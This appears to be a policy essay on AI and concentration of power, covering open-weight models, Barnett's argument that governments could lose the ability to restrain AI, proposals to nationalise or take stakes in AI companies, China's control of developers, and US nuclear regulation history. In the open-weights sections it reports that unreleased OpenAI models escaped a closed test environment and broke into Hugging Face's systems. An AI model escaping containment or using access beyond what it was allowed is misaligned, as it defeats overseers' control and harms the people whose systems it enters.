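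Open-weight models also put pressure on the leading companies, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the developer. Epoch AI found that, from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different method and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

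Earlier open models did well on tests without taking much business from closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues say, with some exaggeration, that "no one actually used" DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025. But they consider Kimi K3 and the newer GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Open models are further behind closed ones in hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months. A study listed for October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months.

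This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that one developer has already pulled out of its rivals' reach. If AI-assisted research were giving the leader a rapidly growing advantage, open models should be falling further and further behind. But Epoch AI's estimate of their overall lag grew only slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026.

Low prices are weaker evidence, because AI would be cheap both in a market that will stay competitive and in one that most companies are about to leave. Korinek and Vipra point out that many internet platforms also began with years of fierce competition and heavy losses, which investors tolerated because they expected the survivors to become monopolists.

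### What a downloaded model leaves out

Downloading Kimi K3 gives a company a good model, but not the chips to run many copies of it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single copy can run on a small cluster. One copy can replace a chatbot subscription, but it can't match a developer with over a million chips, which can run a vast number of copies to do research or sell its products. The fear in Forethought's scenarios was that a leader would command that many copies, and open models do little to prevent that.

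Outsiders can rent compute, and for now the frontier developers don't use plenty of it. Epoch AI warns that the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's supply within a few years. Much of the rest belongs to the five companies that own most compute.

Releasing a model openly doesn't bring it customers either. Google and Microsoft have built AI into Gmail and Office, where people encounter it without choosing it, and OpenAI serves around a billion users. An organization without technical staff may never consider a free model it has to install.

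Outsiders also lack access to the models that companies keep to themselves. The four-month lag is measured from the release of a company's model. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, outsiders are about seven months behind what its own staff can do. Unreleased models can be powerful. According to press reports in Cen and colleagues' data, OpenAI models still in testing escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

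Secrecy may also slow the followers down. Followers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that US officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models. To the extent that the accusation is true, the short lag depends on the leaders selling access to their best models. A developer that kept its best models for internal use could lengthen the lag, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query.

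The supply of open models depends on developers' goodwill or business plans. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark closed in 2026. Chinese companies are now the global default for open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). They could also stop releasing weights, either by choice or under pressure from their government. Users would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those would slowly become obsolete.

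### What rules on releasing open models would do

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the classic case for wide access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if governments licensed the development of powerful models, the models would still exist, but only the licensed companies and the state would have full access to them. He preferred regulating harmful uses and letting society defend itself with the same tools attackers have. In 2023 this was mostly a warning about the future, since no open model was close to GPT-4.

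After Kimi K3's release, the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning the Chinese developers it accused of theft. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which praises open-source software as a shared foundation for American engineers. Xu and colleagues summarise its economic argument as a claim that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories and quotes the letter's argument that closed models are "not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

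Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he has never advocated a ban on open weights. He worries that a developer cannot update or recall a model after publishing it. In a statement for Anthropic, he argues that a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with action against large-scale distillation and limits on the chips that authoritarian states can buy.

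Hacking provides more direct evidence of misuse than biology. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix can become public before users get the update. Researchers at Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open model, could use these fixes to write working attacks on versions that hadn't been updated, for roughly $1,000 each. Users can also strip the safety training from an open model. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. OpenAI could at least switch them off, which nobody could have done if the models had been publicly released.

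Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, as Axios notes, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Masnick (2026), a long-standing critic of technology regulation, thinks Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open models good. This overstates the effect of the testing rule, because a model that passed the tests would be as free as before. The criticism is fairer when applied to distillation if copying helps keep open models so close to closed ones, as seems likely.

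A ban on open weights would give more power to the companies that sell closed models. By August 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models alone. Under a ban, law-abiding businesses would have to return to a handful of closed suppliers, which could raise their prices because they would no longer compete with free models only four months behind their own. Criminals would keep the copies they already had. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. A ban would therefore do more to stop future open models than to contain existing ones.

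It would also fail the government test, because officials would decide what anyone may publish. Mandatory testing is milder, but its effect depends on who can refuse permission and on what grounds. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft of September 2026 would give the federal government that power. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Such protections would make it harder for an official to block a model for giving answers that embarrass the government.

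Forcing developers to be open can also backfire. In Xu and colleagues' model, an incumbent that hopes to keep a customer for years charges a low fee at first. If a law requires full openness, the customer can become almost certain to leave, so the incumbent charges more from the start and the customer builds less. In some cases this early loss is larger than the later gain from easier switching. The effect can disappear if customers can take most of what they have learned to a new supplier.

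Based on the evidence, I would favour tests that apply at a high level of capability and treat open and closed models alike, with a right of appeal to a court.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain developers?

This section has so far described the spread of AI as a check on companies. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026 by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, describes much of this spread as a danger. Barnett argues that governments may one day want to halt or slow the development of advanced AI, and that by then they may be unable to.

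The argument starts from a plan in which states agree to forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and let rival states check that everyone complies. This is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and most of those chips are in relatively few large data centres. Barnett then lists the developments that would defeat the plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The right-hand column below adds the likely effect on the leading companies.

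| Development | How reversible, according to Barnett | Effect on the leading companies' power |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips spread to many owners | Difficult | Weaker, as more rivals can train models |
| Training needs less and less compute | Almost impossible | Unclear, since it helps both leaders and newcomers |
| Someone publishes a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Weaker, as they lose exclusive access |
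| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Stronger |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible | Stronger |

The technical steps in the argument are mostly sound. Files are easy to copy, and no one has a reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. The timing is far less certain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and 100 chips are few enough to escape monitoring. Training the model on 100 chips would become possible in a little over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast rate. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early.

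His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model causes more problems. It covers any system that could substantially help build a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Developers already use AI for much of their programming and research, so some existing models may qualify if the definition is read broadly, which would mean the window has already closed. Under a narrow reading, it may stay open for years.

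The political steps are the least secure. Barnett rates company influence as reversible, but unlike most items on the list, influence can be used to prevent its own reversal. Governments do still have power over AI companies today. In June 2026 the United States issued the first export-control order aimed at specific AI models, all of them Anthropic's, and the company had to comply even as it protested.

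The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and warned that the same reasoning could stop every frontier developer from releasing anything new. Three days after the resulting shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it.

Barnett wants to preserve the power of many governments to stop dangerous training everywhere and to prove to one another that it has stopped. A government could lose its share in that power and still be able to tax an AI company in its own territory, sue it or break it up. His argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than someone worried mainly about corporate power might draw from its subtitle, *How Governments Could Lose Their Ability to Restrain Advanced AI*.

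He recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering those buyers towards cloud services. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also protect the chip makers and cloud companies that are already strongest in the industry, and it would give governments a short list of companies to pressure. He does not weigh these drawbacks. Some of his other recommendations, such as mandatory reporting of capabilities, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, would give officials information without making small companies more dependent on large ones.

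## Would government control of AI development be safer?

Barnett fears that governments will lose the power to stop AI companies. A government could keep that power by taking charge of AI development, and in 2026 American politicians on the left and the right proposed steps toward this.

### Four degrees of control

Under binding direction, a company stays privately owned but must follow government orders. A short-lived example was the export-control order against Anthropic, which the Commerce Department withdrew on 1 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Another tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies fill government orders first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned in early 2026 that he could use it against Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

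Part ownership gives the state shares in a company and any votes or vetoes the deal attaches to them. In a public-private partnership, the government might provide money, sites and security while companies provide researchers and models, and a contract would divide the decisions between them. Full nationalisation gives officials control of the whole company, which they may merge with others into a single national project.

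Nationalising AI development and limiting it to a single project are separate choices, though people often treat them as one. A government could own three competing laboratories, or it could allow only one private company to train frontier models. Some of the dangers people attribute to state control come from having only one project, whoever owns it.

### The case for taking control

Nobody elects the people who run AI companies, and supporters of public ownership think voters should be able to replace whoever makes important decisions about AI. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made this argument in The Guardian in August 2026, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic can stay profitable, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and have free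 rivals that are nearly as good. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders think the government should take them over and split each in two. Public bodies similar to the national laboratories would do the research under Congress's supervision, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like local water or power companies. Cooperation would also replace the duplicate training runs that rival companies now pay for.

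The plan depends on a collapse that may not happen, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown. It also assumes that a federal agency would answer to the public, but most such agencies answer first to the president. The utility half of the plan offers some protection, because one official would find it harder to control data centres with many local owners than a single federal network.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalize AI companies without waiting for them to fail. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with. When he reissued the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

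The law makes confiscation difficult. The act lets a president direct a company's production but does not transfer ownership, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. Federal confiscation could complete that process, unless a law denied the security agencies access to the models.

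Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for government control on security grounds in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a chapter called "The Project", he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from Chinese spies. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement resembling defence contracting. He also thought that a military chain of command and two centuries of constitutional checks were safer than leaving a chief executive in control of superintelligence.

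Aschenbrenner offered this mainly as a forecast. No such project existed in late 2026, but the idea had spread well beyond him. In March, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

### One project or several

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concludes, with little confidence, that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

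A single project would end the race between Western companies, which tempts each of them to neglect safety. The gain may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies at once. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine one another's systems for faults and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors.

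Government control could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 36, a lead of 12 months. If pooling all Western chips saves the United States 6 months, the lead grows to 18, and the United States could use some of that time for safety. But if China responds by doing the same and saves 9 months, the lead falls to 9. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

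A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money for security and closer help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come sooner. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, but admits that its researchers are not security experts. The case for merging projects would be much stronger if one could be adequately protected but three or four could not.

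The main difference between the two arrangements is that a single project would remove two checks that competition provides. Rival companies employ people with the skill to detect a secret loyalty in another company's model and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models to keep customers, which gives everyone else access to nearly the best AI available. A single project would also work more closely with the White House than any one competing company could, because the president would not have to divide attention among several companies.

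A government could try to limit a national project's power by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. But these rules would last only as long as officials wanted them to. A national project would lose nothing if it stopped sharing its models, whereas a company loses customers when it stops selling good products. Forethought found no plan that explained what would make a project respect such limits once it was very powerful.

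The answer also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers at Forethought put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals of its own, below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could argue that every additional project is another chance to build such a system. They might then accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for having fewer projects. That only makes sense if the single remaining project would be more careful than the companies it replaced.

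Partnerships could avoid some of this trade-off. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only safety tests and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Alternatively, separate developers could continue but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The leading developer could also have to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the compute of its best one, which would limit its lead. All these designs still give somebody in government an important veto, but they let other organisations build and inspect advanced AI.

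Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at a project run jointly by several governments. Foreign partners could object to an American president's orders when domestic agencies would not, but the governments would have to agree on who controlled the data centres. Forethought does not plan to continue this research.

### Coercion and AI in the same hands

Nationalisation would put an AI company's money and information under the same authority as the army and the police. It would also make the developer harder to observe, because governments tend to classify research they consider vital to security, as they did with nuclear weapons. Employees who revealed wrongdoing could then face prison as well as dismissal.

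Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the wider case against state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Thierer thinks both lead companies to compete for officials' favour rather than for customers. Both also give officials ways to influence what a model will say. He gives the example of US Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to prevent the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An administration with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change how its model answers political questions.

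Some of Thierer's historical evidence concerns regulation more than ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines from competition for decades without owning them. The chair of the Federal Communications Commission used his power over licences to threaten broadcasters over their coverage. Barring the government from owning shares in AI companies would not prevent either abuse. These cases are better evidence against giving officials broad discretion, which they can have as easily through regulation as through ownership. Thierer himself prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

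Some socialists oppose nationalisation too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and argues that public ownership would not alter that. A government that depended on dividends from AI would have a financial reason to let automation continue.

### Government shares in AI companies

Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI published a plan for a public wealth fund in April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders then announced a bill to take half of every large AI company. When reporters asked Donald Trump about it in June, he said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", according to CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan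 to nationalize AI*. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, disagreed with both. He called Sanders' proposal a "stupidity tax", according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

The proposals differ greatly in how much control they would give officials. The table compares them with two stakes the administration already holds in other companies.

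| Company or plan | Size of stake | Votes and vetoes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 per cent | No board seat; the government votes with the board on most matters | Held |
| US Steel | A single "golden share" | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | Held and used |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50 per cent | Half the votes and half the board | Introduced in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5 per cent of each leading developer | Undecided | Very early talks in July 2026 |

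The US government has more power over US Steel, where it holds a single golden share, than over Intel, where it holds a larger stake. So the 5 per cent figure in OpenAI's proposal reveals little about how much control the stake would bring. SiliconANGLE reported that it was unclear whether officials would seek a golden share's veto over AI companies. Without a new law, a president could use a veto over closures to keep a data centre open, or a veto over product releases to keep a model from the public.

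The Senate bill is much more specific. It would make AI and robotics companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts pay a tax in newly issued shares, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would give the government half of the total. An investor who owned 10 per cent would then own 5. The tax would apply to every class of share, so a founder who held 60 per cent of the votes through special shares would be left with 30.

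An independent commission would hold the government's shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the president would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. The office estimates that a yearly payout of 5 per cent from the fund would be worth more than $1,000 to each American.

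The bill would clearly reduce the power of company leaders. Its effect on government power is more worrying, even though the commission has better protection from the president than an ordinary agency. The commission's representatives would sit on the boards of all the large developers and have to pursue the same public goals at each one, even against shareholders' interests, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. It forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but the American Action Forum, a free-market group, doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same instructions. The bill would not change a Herfindahl-Hirschman index based on market shares, although one shareholder would hold half the votes in every large company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill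 unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

OpenAI's proposal would take much less from the companies, and they may expect something in return. The timing suggests they do. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that the proposal came days after officials had held up one of OpenAI's models. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not agreed to take part. In an earlier essay, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that AI companies offer shares because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the energy the companies use and have governments build public AI models. A tax can raise money for the public without giving the state a reason to protect the companies' share price.

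This conflict of interest could involve large sums. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation, according to figures in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). If blocking an unsafe model reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. A government that owned shares in only one developer would also profit from restricting that developer's rivals. An equal stake in every developer would remove that incentive but give the government an interest in protecting all of them from newcomers.

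Companies can also share their wealth without giving the government shares. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that would start with 5 per cent of its stock. The board could add another 2 per cent of shares for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the plan still needed stockholders' approval and that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. Elon Musk then pledged SpaceX stock to every American child, according to *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026). Such gifts give officials no new power, but they don't necessarily give the public any control either.

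### How China directs private developers

China's leading AI developers are mostly private and compete hard with one another, but the state directs what they may offer. China is therefore a test case for what can happen when a government can give AI developers binding orders and neither courts nor elections restrain it.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Before offering the public a model that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a company must assess the model's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules exempt models that the public cannot use, so a company can develop one internally without taking these steps.

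A technical standard from February 2024 set out the tests. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which include subversion of state power and damage to the national image. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of 500 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of another set of 500 or more that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a developer cannot comply just by making its model avoid politics. Officials call the procedure filing, but it works as a licence because a company cannot launch its service until they accept the file. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so users had plenty of choice, but only among services that met the state's political requirements.

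The state has other ways to influence companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling its shares to the public, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In 2021, a state-backed investor acquired 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. China has made company leaders less able to defy the public authorities, but the public has gained no better means of refusing, correcting or replacing decision-makers. The arrangement therefore meets only half of the company test and fails the government test.

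### Does AI strengthen autocrats?

The best-known evidence comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether AI helps the regime suppress unrest and whether the regime's purchases in turn help AI companies. It compares 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. The contracts show where and when the police and other agencies bought facial recognition.

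Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. Places that buy more surveillance differ from others in many ways, so simply comparing their levels of protest wouldn't show whether the technology reduced it. The researchers instead used the weather, which officials can't control, because people protest more when conditions are good. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology made protest less likely.

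The companies benefited as well. A company that won a facial-recognition contract produced about 49 per cent more software in the following two years than it had before, some of it for commercial customers. By buying tools for political control, the government therefore funded innovation that companies could sell elsewhere. In this pattern, states and companies strengthen each other, while the people under surveillance lose freedom and fund the surveillance through their taxes.

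The study's design is clever but leaves some doubt about whether AI caused the effect. Agencies often bought high-resolution cameras along with the software, so the effect may come from the whole surveillance system more than from its AI. News reports may also leave out some protests because of censorship. The study covers a period before modern chatbots and agents, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI that reads every message.

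Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. After the change, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers who can't identify their opponents have to keep the whole population fairly content, and that surveillance lets them arrest a few people instead and spend less on everyone else. Hadshar similarly fears that AI will remove ordinary people's leverage over governments, but by replacing workers rather than by giving governments more information.

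These effects have limits. In November 2022, people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government abandoned most of those restrictions within weeks. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it made taking part more dangerous, because police later used phone data and facial recognition to find some of the protesters.

Both studies examine a country that was already an autocracy, so they can't show that state control of AI would turn a democracy into one. They do suggest that the risk depends heavily on what a government is allowed to do with AI, whoever owns the developer. Chinese police forces bought their facial recognition from private companies through ordinary procurement contracts, of a kind any democracy could also sign.

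## What did government control of nuclear technology do to power?

The United States, unlike China, was a democracy when its government took control of nuclear technology in 1946. For eight years it held a near-monopoly on the technology, and for another two decades one agency both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry. Elections continued and the courts stayed open throughout. But presidents acquired the power to start a nuclear war without anyone else's approval, and officials more than once withheld safety findings that might have slowed the industry they were supposed to regulate.

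### A monopoly with checks on it

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was accountable to almost nobody. Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how the government kept much of the project's money in an account hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Only a few congressional leaders learned during the war what the money was for. After the war, the Army backed a bill to govern the technology. Congress thought the bill gave the military too much power, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, in the document collection The President and the Bomb. Many of the project's scientists campaigned for a civilian body instead.

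The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it ownership of all fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The commission also owned every plant able to make enough of this material for a bomb. Companies could work for it as contractors, under frequent inspection, but could not own what they produced. The act also imposed harsher secrecy than the commission's advocates had wanted.

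The Act treated all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power as "restricted data" unless the commission chose to release it. Even relevant ideas that private scientists had without government help were therefore secret from the start. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face execution. Inventors had 60 days to report relevant discoveries, and the FBI had to investigate the commission's staff. Because the facts behind decisions were secret, outsiders could hardly correct them.

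Congress did try to limit the commission's power. Its five commissioners served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a protection similar to the one the FTC's commissioners later lost. The commission had to keep a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed", and courts could review the commission's actions. Although the commission was itself the largest monopoly in the field, the Act required it to refuse any licence that might foster a monopoly.

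The checks on weapons were weaker. The president decided each year how much fissile material to make, had to consent to the production of bombs, and could order the commission to give bombs to the armed forces. The Act prevented power from concentrating in companies almost automatically, because no company could own anything important. How far it prevented power from concentrating in the government depended largely on whether 18 members of Congress could find out what the commission was doing.

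### One agency as promoter and regulator

Congress ended the government's monopoly in 1954, mainly because of the Cold War. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, explains that the country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and see much of the technical data, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to make weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's accidents.

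Electricity companies hesitated to build reactors because they were expensive and nobody knew how safe they were. The AEC offered the companies research, subsidies and seven years without fuel charges. Some Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself. Their bill narrowly failed, so the commission needed private reactors to show that its approach worked. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

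The effect of this pressure could be seen in Michigan, where a group of electricity companies applied in January 1956 to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency had not yet decided whether to issue a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the panel's doubts.

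When the Joint Committee asked for the panel's report, the AEC offered it only if the committee would keep it confidential, and it refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit, provided the companies settled the safety questions before running the reactor. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, and the reactor had a partial meltdown in 1966.

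Congress responded by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports and hold public hearings on every reactor application. It attached these reforms to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a law the industry badly wanted. The act added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million that private insurers would offer for each reactor. The commission disliked the reforms but accepted them to get the insurance.

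The new rules didn't end the AEC's secrecy. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested the emergency cooling meant to prevent a meltdown, using a model core 9 inches long. A real core was 144 inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped without reaching the model core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that existing plants were unsafe. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and withheld information from the Joint Committee. It had already diverted money from safety research on existing designs to a new type of reactor it wanted to develop.

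In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had made "a mockery" of a law requiring it to consider environmental harm. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the nuclear industry to stop expecting the commission to defend its interests. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that Congress split the agency in 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a body that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The split was partly a result of distrust of the AEC, but President Nixon had also asked for a separate regulator during the energy crisis, partly because he hoped it would license plants faster.

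The AEC's failures are good evidence against giving one body the job of both making a technology succeed and stopping it when it is dangerous. These failures did not require bribery. Walker and Wellock think the commissioners took safety seriously, but found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors. The Joint Committee also wanted rapid development, which made it a less reliable check on the AEC than one would expect from its legal powers.

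Opening the market did not spread power widely among companies either. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but attract more orders. Its main rival, Westinghouse, made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Orders rose to 31 reactors in 1967. Few smaller suppliers could have survived at those prices.

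### Did the bomb make presidents more powerful?

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project became the model for the modern presidency. A president had spent about $2 billion on a secret weapon without public debate, and later presidents used the same secrecy for spying, covert operations and undeclared wars. Because a president might have only minutes to answer a Soviet attack, Americans became used to having one person permanently in command. Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, last did so in 1942.

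In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. Congress once had to vote for a war, and then many citizens had to agree to fight it, so people could stop a bad war by refusing to take part. With nuclear weapons, one person can give the order and a small number of officers can kill millions. Scarry concludes that the United States has to give up the weapons, because no safeguard inside the executive can replace that consent. Forethought makes much the same argument about robot soldiers.

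But presidential power was growing long before 1945. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court during the Civil War, and in 1940 Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain 50 destroyers in exchange for military bases without asking Congress. In *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. traced the growth of presidential war powers back to the early republic. The Cold War would have given presidents reasons for secret agencies and a large standing army even without the bomb. In 1950, Harry Truman sent conventional forces to fight in Korea without a declaration of war.

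The President and the Bomb points out that the 1946 Act, often cited as the basis of the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, covers who makes and holds the weapons but not their use. Truman took control partly to restrain the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority, and for most of his presidency the civilian AEC held almost the entire stockpile. Dwight Eisenhower later moved most of the weapons to the armed forces and authorised some commanders to use them in an emergency if they couldn't reach him, so in practice the president was not the only person who could start a nuclear war.

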